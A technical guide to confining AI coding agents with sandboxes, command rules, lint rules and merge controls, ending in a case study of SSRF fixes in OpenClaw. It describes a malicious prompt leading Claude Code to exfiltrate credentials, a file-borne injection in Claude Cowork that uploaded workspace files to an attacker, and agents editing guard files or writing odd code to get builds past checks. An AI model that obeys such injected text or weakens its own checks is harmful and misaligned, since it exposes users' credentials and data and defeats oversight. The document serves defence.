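`--unshare-all` cuts the process off from the host's network, and `--clearenv` removes inherited environment variables. The command mounts system programs and the runner's code read-only. The developer's home directory isn't mounted, so a test can't read cloud credentials stored there. Tests can still start a server and connect to it inside the sandbox, but they can't reach a database on the host.

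Installing packages usually requires a network, so the team should do it before removing network access. Similarly, the setup phase in Codex cloud can download dependencies and use secrets. Codex cloud then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent has no internet access by default. Installation also runs code from the packages, so it needs its own sandbox.

A sandbox limits only the processes inside it. If the test-running process can contact a background service on the host, the service acts with its own permissions. Codex's network proxy therefore blocks local sockets unless the configuration lists them. It also blocks host names that resolve to private addresses, but OpenAI describes this check as best-effort and recommends lower-level network controls where hostile DNS is a concern.

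Codex's Linux sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container, because Docker can block the kernel features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests running Codex without its own sandbox and relying on the container, but a malicious project can then send out anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials.

A sandbox also doesn't protect files that the process has permission to change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access, with consequences including lost and corrupted data. It proposes file systems that can undo an agent's changes. The example agent can achieve something similar by running tests on a copy of the project and deleting the copy afterwards.

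### Why coding agents also check command text

A general coding agent can't work with only two test commands, because it has to run commands that nobody listed in advance. Some of those commands have legitimate reasons to leave the sandbox. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* distinguishes what the agent can touch from when it must ask for permission. A sandbox controls the first, and rules on command text mainly control the second.

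Codex's rules compare the start of a command with a pattern. OpenAI's *Rules* gives this example, shortened here:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "view"],
    decision = "prompt",
)
```

This rule makes Codex ask the user before running `gh pr view 7888` outside the sandbox. A rule can also allow a command without asking or forbid it. If several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. Codex splits a simple script such as `git add . && git push` into two commands and checks each one. If the script contains variables, redirection or other complex shell features, Codex checks it as a single command.

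Text rules can fail because a command's text doesn't determine everything the resulting processes will do. A sandbox restricts those processes regardless of the text. But an `allow` rule in Codex lets the command run outside the sandbox, so an overly broad rule removes the protection that would have contained a mistake. OpenAI labels the feature experimental, and users should be careful when Codex proposes a new rule.

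OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses these rules itself. Common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, which reduces interruptions, while specific dangerous commands need approval or are blocked.

Claude Code has `allow`, `ask` and `deny` rules for its tools. A rule can stop the file-reading tool from opening a directory, but it doesn't restrict a process that the shell tool has already started. The optional sandbox applies to the shell and everything it starts. According to UT Austin, it is off by default, so users who rely only on the rules may have less protection than they expect.

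Asking users to write the rules doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a controlled study of 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Those who wrote reusable rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved actions individually, but their rules blocked less overreach than either of the two comparison systems. Most of the rules required the agent to ask for approval, and users had approved most of the overreach that went ahead. Software developers might do better, but the result is a good reason not to rely on user approval alone.

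### Anthropic's experience with containing Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that Claude Code originally asked for approval before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox that allows reads, limits writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%, which shows that a firm boundary can make an agent easier to use, though the figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

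Anthropic also built an automatic mode in which a model approves commands. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore treats it as an additional layer inside a sandbox.

In a February 2026 security exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt asked Claude to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so defences that looked for departures from the user's instructions had nothing to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach would have prevented the theft regardless of who wrote the prompt.

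Network restrictions can also allow too much. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's API. In a reported attack, a malicious file supplied instructions and an attacker's API key, and Claude used the key to upload files from the workspace to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only the virtual machine's own session token.

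The example's fetching process could have the same problem, so it should add the provider key itself and send `ask_model` requests to one fixed endpoint.

Several other vulnerabilities were exploitable before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted a folder. In one case, a settings file in a downloaded repository could define a command that ran at start-up. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user consents. Similarly, the example launcher should set up the test sandbox before running anything that reads the project's configuration.

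Cowork's design also supports the case for separating planning from code execution. The agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, which let Claude help diagnose these failures. It also moved local MCP servers outside, where the virtual machine no longer restricts them, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

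Stronger isolation also prevented companies' security software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs, but they do not replace live monitoring.

Anthropic found that established hypervisors and system-call filters held up better than its own custom components. This is one company's assessment of its own products, but it supports using bubblewrap or a virtual machine instead of writing a new sandbox.

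### Restricting tools that nobody has reviewed

A fixed sandbox works less well when a tool needs different permissions for different tasks. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) combine static analysis with small sandboxes inside the tool's code.

The analysis finds operations such as file writes and network requests, then summarizes what the tool could do. The tool's developer wraps each sensitive operation in a function that checks a policy when it runs. A second analysis confirms that every sensitive operation has a wrapper and that the code can't alter the policy. Before calling the tool, the client program compares the summary with what the current task permits.

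Most of these wrappers check calls inside the same process, which is normally weak protection. Here, the static analysis strengthens it by looking for ways around the wrappers. For shell commands, the prototype uses a separate environment that keeps file changes temporary until it has checked them.

Adam and colleagues tested the prototype on a tool server written in Rust. They used three scenarios, each with a harmless version and a version that broke the policy:

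| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Policy violations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Combined approach | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In one scenario, a file-writing tool secretly sent usage data over the network. The fixed sandbox allowed this, but the combined approach blocked it when the developer was working on private code.

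Three scenarios are too few to estimate how well the method works in general. The experiment also assumed that a correct policy was already available for each call. A remote server would have to prove that it was running the analyzed code. Extending the method to Python or JavaScript would be harder, and the analysis would probably reject more legitimate calls.

The paper doesn't measure running time or memory use. The clearest drawback is the developer effort needed to add the wrappers and pass a policy to each one. *AgentBound* (2025), which restricts MCP servers from outside and can generate their permission lists automatically, reports negligible performance overhead. That result doesn't apply to wrappers inside a tool, so a team considering them would need to measure the delay on its own workload.

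## Combining static rules and removal in one repository

The example team can now use lint rules, narrow functions and restricted processes. The team has to add them in an order that keeps the agent working, because removing a primitive breaks every caller that still depends on it.

### The build order

1. Choose an owner module for each primitive. In the example these are `process-runner.ts` and `http-client.ts`.
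2. Move every caller to a narrow function, then delete the broad wrapper.
3. Close the package boundary around the owner module.
4. Deny the primitive in every process that doesn't need it.
5. Add a static rule that reports attempts early and names the approved function.

Most of the work is in step 2. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) gives a useful test for the new functions. It calls a module a "safe abstraction" if the module checks or guarantees every safety condition itself, leaving none for its callers to meet. `runSuite` passes this test, but `runCommand` doesn't.

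The team can migrate callers one at a time while `runCommand` still exists. When the team deletes it, the TypeScript compiler reports every remaining ordinary import of it, which helps check the inventory with little extra work.

Steps 3 and 4 have to come after this, because if the team denied child processes first, the log trimmer would fail with `ERR_ACCESS_DENIED` the next time it tried to get the commit hash.

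The rule comes last because its message has to name functions that already exist. If the team forbids `child_process` before writing `runSuite`, a developer whose build is blocked has no approved alternative, and the quickest way to unblock it is to write a new wrapper or add a comment that disables the rule. By step 5 there should also be no violations left, so the rule can block merges from its first day.

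### What each layer does and when it runs

| Moment | What runs | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | The import restriction, on the open file | Name the approved function while the author is still writing |
| Commit | The same rule, on changed files | Catch edits from people and agents without editor support |
| Merge check | The same rule, on the whole repository | Block the change |
| Build | The compiler and the package's export map | Reject imports of unlisted files |
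| Start-up | The launcher | Start each process with only its own permissions |
| Run time | Permission checks, the sandbox and the lookup in `runSuite` | Refuse the operation |

The rule runs three times because the early runs are convenient but optional. A developer can skip a commit hook with `git commit --no-verify`, so only the merge check can block a change reliably. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* similarly recommends running fast checks before the commit, then again in the pipeline alongside slower ones. It also suggests continuous checks for problems that build up gradually. The call-graph search from `exec` would fit among these continuous checks, perhaps as a weekly job on merged code.

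Google builds its checks into the compiler, so developers see problems almost immediately. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, cite research showing that developers are less likely to fix a problem reported after they have submitted the code.

The static rule's error message explains the boundary, and the runtime denial enforces it even when the rule misses a violation. Suppose a coding agent adds `spawn("git", ["rev-parse", "HEAD"])` to the log trimmer. Without the rule, the change may merge and fail weeks later with an access error that doesn't mention `currentCommit`. With the rule, the agent sees that name in an error message within seconds. If the agent instead loads `child_process` in a way that the rule misses, it gets no explanation, but the planning process still can't start a program.

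The team can therefore write the rule for clarity and accept that it misses some cases. It can't accept a missing denial, which is easy to overlook because the agent works normally without it. A few lines at the start of the planning process catch a forgotten flag:

```ts
if (!process.permission || process.permission.has("child")) {
  throw new Error("The planning process can start programs.");
}
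```

Google pairs the two layers similarly in the browser. *Trusted Types* (Kotowicz, 2021) describes a browser feature that adds runtime guarantees to static analysis of source code.

### What only a rule can catch

The test-running process must be able to start programs, so the permission system can't block unsafe uses of `exec` there while allowing safe ones. If someone added the unsafe `filter` parameter described earlier to `runSuite`, the process would still have permission to run the resulting command.

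Kern explains that a runtime check is difficult in such cases because a command's safety depends on where its parts came from, and an ordinary string doesn't record that. Google's database functions therefore accept only the type `TrustedSqlString`. Developers build its values from text written in the source code, and a compile-time check can enforce this.

The example team can add a much simpler check for the owner module:

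```js
{
  files: ["**/process-runner.ts"],
  rules: {
    "no-restricted-syntax": ["error", {
      selector: "CallExpression[callee.name='exec'] > " +
        ":matches(TemplateLiteral, BinaryExpression)",
      message: "Add a fixed command to suites instead.",
    }],
  },
}
```

This rule reports `exec(command + " " + filter)`, but not code that joins the strings on the line before. Its config entry also replaces any earlier `no-restricted-syntax` options for that file, because ESLint doesn't merge them. If the team also uses `no-restricted-syntax` to ban dynamic imports of `child_process`, it has to repeat that selector in this entry.

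Rules can also limit which files can use a permitted function. `postToProvider` is meant only for the harness, and a rule can report any tool file that imports it. Node.js can't enforce this limit at run time if the harness and the tool share a process.

### Introducing a rule into old code

Suppose the team takes over an older agent in which 14 files import `child_process`. Turning the rule on would block every merge until somebody had rewritten all 14. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a baseline list for this situation. The team creates it with one command:

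```sh
eslint --suppress-rule no-restricted-imports
```

According to ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions*, the `--suppress-rule` flag records a rule's existing violations in `eslint-suppressions.json`, and later runs report only new ones. The `--suppress-all` flag does the same for every rule set to "error", which could hide unrelated problems.

The baseline list stores the number of violations allowed for each rule in each file but doesn't specify which lines. A developer can therefore replace one forbidden import in a file with another without causing an error.

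When someone fixes a violation, ESLint fails until they remove the old entry with `--prune-suppressions`, because a leftover entry could allow a new violation. ESLint (2025) later added `--pass-on-unpruned-suppressions`, which the merge check shouldn't use. Version 9, which introduced these features, reached its end of life in August 2026, so a new project should start with a later version.

ESLint doesn't stop anyone from running the first command again and committing a longer list. To make sure that the list can only shrink, the merge check can compare it with the one on the main branch:

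```js
for (const [file, rules] of Object.entries(proposed)) {
  for (const [rule, { count }] of Object.entries(rules)) {
    const allowed = current[file]?.[rule]?.count ?? 0;
    if (count > allowed) {
      throw new Error(`${file}: ${rule} rose from ${allowed} to ${count}`);
    }
  }
}
```

A renamed file looks like a new entry to this script, so the script has to follow renames or somebody has to approve them.

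In an existing codebase, the team should turn the rule on as soon as the first narrow function exists, so the problem doesn't grow while the team moves the remaining callers. The team can then use the baseline to tell when step 4 is possible. A process that runs any file listed in the baseline may still need permission to start programs. Once those entries are gone, the team can try denying that permission.

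Some exceptions are permanent, and a baseline gives no reasons for them. A comment can:

```ts
// eslint-disable-next-line no-restricted-imports -- owner: release-team; tags releases with git; review by 2027-03
```

ESLint accepts the text after the two hyphens but doesn't require it, so the team needs a small check that rejects comments without a reason and an owner. The method's weakness is that anyone who can edit the file, including a coding agent, can add the comment.

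Kern recommends a central allowlist managed by experts. A module must be on the list before it can contain a risky operation, so the experts can review it first. They should read the whole module, since the code that makes an operation safe may be far from the call. In a small repository, a simple text search before each merge can enforce the list.

A central list is the better choice for code that starts processes. The team can run the import restriction separately with `--no-inline-config`, which makes ESLint ignore disabling comments, and still allow those comments for less important rules.

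The check also has to fail if it can't read a file. ESLint treats a syntax error as a failure, but a home-made scanner may catch the error and skip the file. Files outside the rule's scope also go unexamined. For instance, the pattern `src/**/*.ts` doesn't match a new file ending in `.mts`. Comparing the scanned files with the output of `git ls-files` would reveal any that were missed. ESLint's exit code is 1 when it finds violations and 2 when it crashes or has a configuration problem, so the merge check should treat any code except 0 as a failure.

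### Who may change the guards

Most of these protections are ordinary files, and a small edit can switch them off:

| File | An edit that weakens the boundary |
|---|---|
| `eslint.config.js` | Exempting another file |
| `eslint-suppressions.json` | Raising a count |
| `package.json` | Replacing the lint command with one that always succeeds |
| Merge workflow | Ignoring the check's exit code |
| Launcher | Adding `--allow-child-process` |
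| Owner module | Exporting a broad function |

A coding agent asked to fix a build could make any of these edits. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the files are in the workspace the agent has to edit. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns that an agent in one of its sandboxes can change lint settings, build files, Git hooks and merge workflows. By default, the changes appear on the host immediately. If the agent edits a commit hook, the hook may run outside the sandbox the next time the developer commits. Docker advises reviewing the agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

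Coding agents protect some of these files themselves. According to OpenAI, Codex can't write to `.git` or to existing `.codex` and `.agents` directories in its default mode for editing a workspace. This keeps it from changing its own settings or the Git hooks stored in `.git`, but the protected paths don't include `eslint.config.js` or `.github/workflows`.

Claude Code treats several directories as protected paths, including `.git`, `.claude` and `.husky`, which often contains commit hooks. Anthropic warns that the `bypassPermissions` mode skips permission prompts for these paths too. An administrator can disable that mode in settings that individual users can't override.

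Local protection doesn't address most entries in the table, so the final control has to be at the merge. On GitHub, a `CODEOWNERS` file can assign the guard files to particular people, and a branch rule can require their approval. The coding agent needs its own account, without the right to approve changes or bypass the rule. The agent can still propose changes to a guard, but a person has to approve them.

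For an ordinary pull request, GitHub runs the version of the merge workflow in that pull request, so an agent that edits the workflow can change the check on its own work. Owner approval guards against this, as does a required workflow that the organisation keeps in a separate repository.

The baseline file can stay off the owners' list if the comparison script and the workflow are on it. The script prevents the baseline from growing, and keeping the file off the list lets agents fix old violations and remove their entries without waiting for approval.

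### OpenAI's agent-written repository

*Harness Engineering* (Lopopolo, February 2026) describes a project in which Codex wrote guard files, the tests, the merge configuration and the scripts that manage the repository. Three engineers, later seven, built the million-line product by using Codex to open and merge roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex often merged its own changes, and human review was optional.

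The Codex-written linters and structural tests, which include repair instructions, enforce a fixed order of layers, from data types to the user interface. Shared services such as authentication and telemetry enter through a single interface called Providers, which works much like an owner module.

The repository has few checks that block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes much faster than people can review them, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work. He adds that having so few blocking checks would be irresponsible in a project with fewer changes. Background agents look for deviations from the project's rules and open small pull requests to fix them.

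That argument works for a misplaced dependency between layers, which a later commit can repair, but not for a log trimmer that can start processes, because no commit can undo the theft of a key. A team that copies OpenAI's approach should make the rule on dangerous primitives one of its few blocking checks.

Lopopolo reports no security results, such as the number of vulnerabilities in the product. In a memo also called *Harness Engineering*, Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks notes that all the measures concern maintainability and that the account omits how the team verified the software's behaviour. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. The project is good evidence that agents can write and follow many custom rules, but not that such rules confine anything dangerous.

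### Google's safe interfaces

Google has combined static rules and removal for longer, and its record includes vulnerability counts. It mainly targeted cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's text runs as code in another person's browser. The dangerous primitives are browser features such as `innerHTML`, which turns a string into part of a web page.

In early 2018, Google started applying mandatory compile-time checks to all its JavaScript. The checks reject direct use of the dangerous features. Developers call safe versions, which accept only special types such as `SafeHtml`. Only approved functions can create values of those types, and one of these functions removes dangerous parts from untrusted text. The checker uses the syntax tree and type information but doesn't trace data flow, which keeps it fast enough for a very large codebase. When it rejects a line, it suggests a fix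 that uses the right safe function where possible.

Google exempted old violations automatically each time it added a check, and a security team approved any changes to the exemption list. Wang and colleagues report that by the end of 2020, less than 1% of over a million JavaScript files had an exemption. The number was falling even though Google kept adding checks.

Reviewers also had little work. Over five months from October 2018, the security team received on average fewer than eight exemption requests a week from an organisation with tens of thousands of web developers. This suggests that the safe functions covered nearly everything people needed. If a smaller project keeps getting requests, its owner module probably lacks a useful function.

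One heavily developed product had ten reported XSS vulnerabilities of the relevant type in the year before it adopted the system, two in the year of adoption and one in the year after. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have helped. But across the company, a growing share of the remaining vulnerabilities came from old code that didn't use the safe functions, as one would expect if those functions were working.

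Later figures support this. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), Kern recalls that a large application such as Gmail used to have tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year. By 2024, the yearly total for all applications built on Google's safe frameworks was in the low single digits. Kern's 2025 article reports that hundreds of these applications together have recently averaged less than one XSS report a year, and that applications using the safe database functions have had no reported SQL injection vulnerabilities for more than a decade.

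The people who built the system reported these results. Because the results cover several measures together, including browser checks at run time, they support pairing rules with safe interfaces but can't show how much the rules contributed. They also concern code injection, so applying them to functions that start processes is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

A more important difference is who writes the code. Google's checks have known gaps. In TypeScript, for example, a developer can bypass one by converting a value to `unknown` and then to another type. Wang and colleagues consider deliberate bypasses negligible because such code looks odd and reviewers would notice it. Kern likewise says the approach is meant for well-intentioned developers, not malicious ones. A coding agent, however, may try odd-looking code until the build passes, and a repository like OpenAI's may have no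 human reviewer. Such a repository has to rely more on denial at run time.

### Rules alone or removal first

The main reason to use only rules is that they are easier and less risky to adopt than removal. The import restriction takes a few lines, doesn't change how the agent runs and, with a baseline, can cover an old repository the same day. It catches ordinary mistakes and slows the gradual build-up of violations. Removal requires the team to redesign functions and perhaps split the program into several processes, and a mistake there can break a feature for users. Rules alone may be enough for a prototype that handles only its developer's own files and has no valuable credentials.

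A rule without a narrow function leaves developers who need the primitive with only two options, an exemption or a wrapper. Both accumulate while the build continues to pass. Google avoided this by also building the safe functions, so its low vulnerability counts aren't evidence for rules alone. Kern also argues that reviews, testing and static analysis after the code is written find only a fraction of common defects.

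Removal should come first for an agent that reads web pages or other people's repositories, because an attacker may be able to influence what its tools do. The team can benefit before finishing all five steps. In the example agent, replacing `runCommand` with `runSuite` takes perhaps a day and removes the model's ability to choose a command. The team can split the processes afterward, while the rule and its baseline continue to prevent new imports.

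Sometimes removal takes about as much work as writing the lint rule. An agent that only fetches documentation never needs to start a program, so the team can run it with `--permission`, grant the file and network access it needs, and leave out `--allow-child-process`. This also covers the installed packages that the lint rule doesn't scan.

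## Example from practice: outbound requests in OpenClaw, February to March 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own devices and use through their existing chat services. Extensions connect these services, called channels, to a central program called the gateway. The extensions need network access, for example to log in to a chat server or download a picture. The dangerous primitive is a raw network request, usually a call to the global function `fetch`.

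`fetch(url)` connects from the machine it runs on. That machine can often reach addresses that outsiders can't, such as a database that accepts only local connections or the service that gives a cloud server its credentials. An attacker who can influence the URL may be able to make OpenClaw send a request to one of these addresses. This attack is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

OpenClaw's defence is a shared function, `fetchWithSsrFGuard`, which has a similar role to `http-client.ts` in the 60-module agent. It protects a request in four ways:

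1. It refuses blocked host names and, if the caller supplies a list of allowed hosts, any host not on it.
2. It looks up the host's IP address and refuses private and internal addresses.
3. It connects to the address it has just checked, so a second lookup can't produce a different one. This is called DNS pinning.
4. It repeats the checks whenever a server redirects the request.

None of this helps if an extension calls `fetch` directly. In under two months, OpenClaw fixed four flaws of that kind and two in the guard itself:

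| Fixed in version | Made public | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.2 | 17 February | The Image tool fetched web addresses without SSRF checks |
| 2026.2.14 | 15 February | The Tlon extension sent login requests to unchecked addresses |
| 2026.2.22 | 4 March | The guard didn't recognise some internal addresses |
| 2026.2.26 | 3 March | Some Microsoft Teams downloads didn't use the shared guard |
| 2026.3.2 | 3 March | Proxy settings could undo the guard's DNS pinning |
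| 2026.3.25 or 2026.3.28 | 29 March | Several channel extensions still called raw `fetch` |

The version numbers roughly follow the calendar. For example, OpenClaw's update feed dates version 2026.2.22 to the early hours of 23 February.

### Requests that skipped the guard

The Image tool lets the assistant view an image from a file or web address. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw affected by SSRF in Image Tool Remote Fetch* (2026), the fix sent the tool's web requests through the guard. GitHub rates the flaw as high severity (7.6 out of 10) but describes several limits on an attacker. The tool is built to accept images, so it would usually reject the text that most internal services return. It also can't add the headers that some cloud credential services require.

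The next flaw was in an optional extension for Tlon, a messaging app on the Urbit network, whose users can run their own servers. VulnCheck's *Server-Side Request Forgery in Tlon Extension Authentication* (2026) reports that the extension sent login requests to a server address from its settings without properly validating the address. The flaw is CVE-2026-28476 in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

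The fix, OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden tlon Urbit requests against SSRF*, replaced the `fetch` call in the login code with a function that applies an SSRF policy. It also replaced the third-party package `@urbit/http-api` with a client in OpenClaw's own code, where a static rule can check its requests.

Some people run their Urbit server at home, so a ban on private addresses would have broken their configuration. The new version refuses these addresses unless the user turns on `allowPrivateNetwork`, and the set-up program prompts for confirmation if an address looks private. OpenClaw added a test for each setting. One attempts a login to the local machine and checks that the function refuses and never calls `fetch`. The other turns the option on and checks that the login succeeds.

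This fix changed only the Tlon extension. Microsoft Teams downloads already had some protection of their own, but it was inconsistent. According to GitHub's advisory *OpenClaw* (2026), parts of the Teams code used the extension's own fetching logic, so the rules for hosts and redirects depended on which code path handled the download. GitHub rates this as low severity, 2.3 out of 10.

One commit in OpenClaw's repository addresses a reported SSRF problem by giving the Teams extension its own guard function, `safeFetch`, which checks each redirect against the allowed host names. This is a reasonable way to fix one extension, but later improvements to the shared guard don't automatically reach `safeFetch`. The fix in 2026.2.26 moved the Teams downloads to the shared guard and put the code for interpreting lists of allowed hosts in one place.

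A month later, another GitHub advisory, also titled *OpenClaw* (2026), reported that several channel extensions still called raw `fetch` with addresses from their settings. GitHub describes this as an incomplete fix for the Tlon flaw. Judging by the version numbers, the two fixes came nearly six weeks apart. When the team fixed Tlon, it could have found these calls by searching the extensions for other uses of `fetch`, as in the direct-use search described earlier.

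How serious this last flaw is depends on who can influence the settings. An operator normally chooses the chat server, so an attacker has to change that choice or control the server's domain name. GitHub rates the flaw high severity, while VulnCheck gives it a medium score of 5.3, according to *CVE-2026-35629 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

The sources also differ on which version contains the fix. NVD and the text of GitHub's advisory give 2026.3.25, but the advisory's machine-readable data gives 2026.3.28. Operators should treat 2026.3.28 as the minimum, especially since automated scanners usually read the machine-readable data.

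### Faults in the guard itself

GitHub's *OpenClaw has incomplete IPv4 special-use SSRF blocking in web fetch guard* (2026) reports that the guard's function for recognising internal addresses left out several special-use ranges, so the guard could allow a request that it should have refused. OpenClaw added the ranges, then gave the gateway, browser and private-network code one shared way to classify addresses, which reduces the chance of separate lists becoming inconsistent.

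The proxy flaw was in the step between checking an address and connecting to it. Many organisations send outgoing traffic through a proxy set with environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw's web tools strict URL guard could lose DNS pinning* (2026), the guard could check one address and then hand the request to the proxy, which chose its own route and might be able to reach internal services. After the fix, requests to untrusted addresses keep the pinned address, and operators must explicitly enable the proxy route for endpoints they trust.

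A static rule on callers can't find either fault, because the callers were using the approved function. Finding them requires testing the guard with difficult addresses and the network settings that operators really use. One correction to a shared guard protects every caller that uses it.

A network restriction outside the program could limit both kinds of flaw. For instance, a firewall could stop the gateway from connecting to internal addresses, except a home Urbit server the operator has approved. If the gateway uses a proxy, the proxy needs the same restriction, because the firewall can filter only the connection to the proxy.

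OpenClaw's sandbox probably wouldn't have helped with the Tlon flaw. The documentation describes a trusted gateway kept separate from untrusted execution, and the Tlon requests came from the gateway. The sandbox is also off by default.

### The rule against raw `fetch`

OpenClaw's repository contains static rules for several of its internal boundaries. The `check` command in `package.json` runs the formatter, the type checker and a general linter, followed by nine rules written for this project. One forbids reading the body of an incoming web request with low-level functions. Another is `lint:tmp:no-raw-channel-fetch`, whose name suggests that it forbids direct `fetch` calls in channel code. The command stops at the first failure, so a merge workflow that requires it to succeed would block any change that fails one of these checks.

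It isn't clear when the project added the `fetch` rule. The advisories don't mention the rule, and `package.json` doesn't show when it was added, which folders it scanned or which calls it exempted. The project may have added it after version 2026.3.24, perhaps while cleaning up the remaining raw calls. The rule may also have been running earlier, with those calls exempted or some extensions outside its scope. The raw calls in version 2026.3.24 therefore aren't evidence that the rule failed or caused the gap.

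A team that finds a similar gap in its own repository can use Git to work out what happened. `git log -S "no-raw-fetch" -- package.json` lists the commits that added or removed a rule of that name. The team can then check out the vulnerable release and run the rule on the files that the fix changed. If the rule reports no violations, its scope and exemption list are the first places to look.

OpenClaw's repository also has a shared engine for rules about particular function calls. It works as follows:

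1. The engine collects the TypeScript files in the rule's chosen folders and skips any paths the rule excludes.
2. It passes each file to the rule's own search function, which returns the line numbers of forbidden calls.
3. It combines the file's path with each line number, giving a call site such as `extensions/example/client.ts:40`.
4. It drops the call sites that the rule permits.
5. If any remain, it prints them and exits with an error.

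This makes a new rule easy to write, since the author needs only a search function, a choice of folders and a list of exceptions. But if the list identifies calls by line number, it becomes inaccurate as people edit the code.

Suppose the list permits a `fetch` call on line 40 of `client.ts`. A developer adds three imports at the top of the file, which moves the call to line 43. The check fails, although nobody has touched the call, so the developer changes `:40` to `:43` in the list. After a few such failures, people may start to update the numbers without looking at the code. A reviewer who sees only the changed number can't tell whether line 43 contains the old call or a new one.

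The list can also permit too much. The entry for line 40 still matches if a developer replaces the call there with a `fetch` to a different address, or adds a second call on the same line. If the developer deletes the call, the entry stays in the list because the engine doesn't look for unused entries. A later edit could then put a new raw call on line 40, and the check would pass.

A small change would make the engine fail when a listed call site no longer contains a forbidden call. That would remove most outdated entries, though it wouldn't detect when one forbidden call replaces another on the same line. Storing the call's text alongside its path would catch many replacements and wouldn't break each time the line moves.

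### What the tests show about the rules

OpenClaw tests some of these rules with short pieces of source code. For example, a separate rule covers `window.open`, the browser function that opens a new tab or window. The tests check that this rule reports `window.open(...)` and `globalThis.open(...)` but ignores the same text in comments and strings.

Another test stores the `open` function in a variable and calls it through that variable, then calls `(window as Window).open` directly with the same address. The test passes only if the rule reports just the direct call. Both calls open the same page, but the rule doesn't track functions stored in variables. If someone later closes this gap, the test will fail and need updating.

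Having the gap in a test is useful, but it is easy to overlook because the test's title mentions parentheses and type assertions, not stored functions. Someone reading only the titles could believe that the rule covers every use of `window.open`. A separate test called "does not report calls through a stored reference" would be clearer. These tests don't show how the `fetch` rule treats stored references, since it may use a different search function.

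### Narrowing what extensions can import

OpenClaw's *Repository Guidelines* (2026) designate `src/plugin-sdk/` as the public contract that extensions may import, separate from the implementation of channels and plugins. But a proposed change to OpenClaw's repository describes the code as "transitional" and notes that some bundled plugins still imported core files directly.

The proposal adds a rule that compares these imports with a baseline list and rejects new ones. The list is 8,466 lines long, which suggests how much work it would take to move everything to the public interface at once. Each entry records a file and the module it imports, so it still matches when code moves within the file, unlike an entry based on line numbers. However, once an import is listed, the file can use anything that module exports.

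When a developer removes a listed import, the proposed script prints a reminder to delete its entry but still passes. Until someone deletes the entry, the import can return without an error. The script also skips any extension folder without a manifest (the file that describes a plugin) and silently ignores folders it can't read. Adding a forbidden import to a folder without a manifest would show whether this gap matters in practice.

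The project later removed several broad import surfaces. OpenClaw's *Plugin SDK migration* explains that these let plugins reach almost anything from a single entry point. One, `infra-runtime`, combined network and proxy helpers with file helpers, delivery queues and other functions. Another, `extension-api`, gave plugins direct access to parts of the host program, such as its agent runner. On 30 September 2026, the owners of the plugin interface approved the removal of the last group, which included `infra-runtime`. Plugin authors now import smaller modules with documented purposes.

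OpenClaw's stated reasons for the change are slow start-up, circular dependencies and an unclear interface. The project doesn't present the change as a defence against SSRF, and raw `fetch` is still available because it needs no import. The change helps network security indirectly, because with fewer helpers available, plugin authors can more easily find the approved one and reviewers can more easily notice an unusual import.

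OpenClaw's documentation recommends `saveRemoteMedia(...)` for plugins that download and store a file from a URL. A plugin that needs its own login or redirect handling can instead fetch the file itself and pass the response to `saveResponseMedia(...)`. In that case, the plugin makes the request before it calls `saveResponseMedia(...)`, so the plugin's own code has to apply the SSRF checks.

OpenClaw did remove a capability in another part of the interface. Plugins that handle gateway requests used to receive the shared tables that the gateway uses to queue and cancel chat runs, and could change them directly. OpenClaw no longer passes these tables to plugins, and trying to read one produces the error `PLUGIN_CAPABILITY_REMOVED`. A plugin that needs to cancel a run now calls a gateway method, which checks whether the current caller is allowed to cancel it.

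Doing the same for network requests would be harder. OpenClaw would have to run extensions in something like the SES compartments described earlier and find a way to support chat libraries that open their own connections. This would also change its trust model. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory on an unrelated flaw, notes that OpenClaw treats installed plugins as trusted unless they cross a separate boundary such as a sandbox. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the import rules to contain a malicious plugin.

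## Testing that the restrictions hold

A missing restriction doesn't change how the agent behaves in normal use, so nobody notices it. In several 2026 incidents, AI models under evaluation had access to outside systems that they weren't supposed to have. The only way to find such a gap early is to attempt the forbidden operations and see what stops them.

### Testing the static rule

ESLint's developers already test `no-restricted-imports`, so the team needs to test its own configuration. ESLint can check a string of code as though it were in a particular file, which makes the tests short:

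```js
const eslint = new ESLint();

async function violations(code, filePath) {
  const [result] = await eslint.lintText(code, { filePath });
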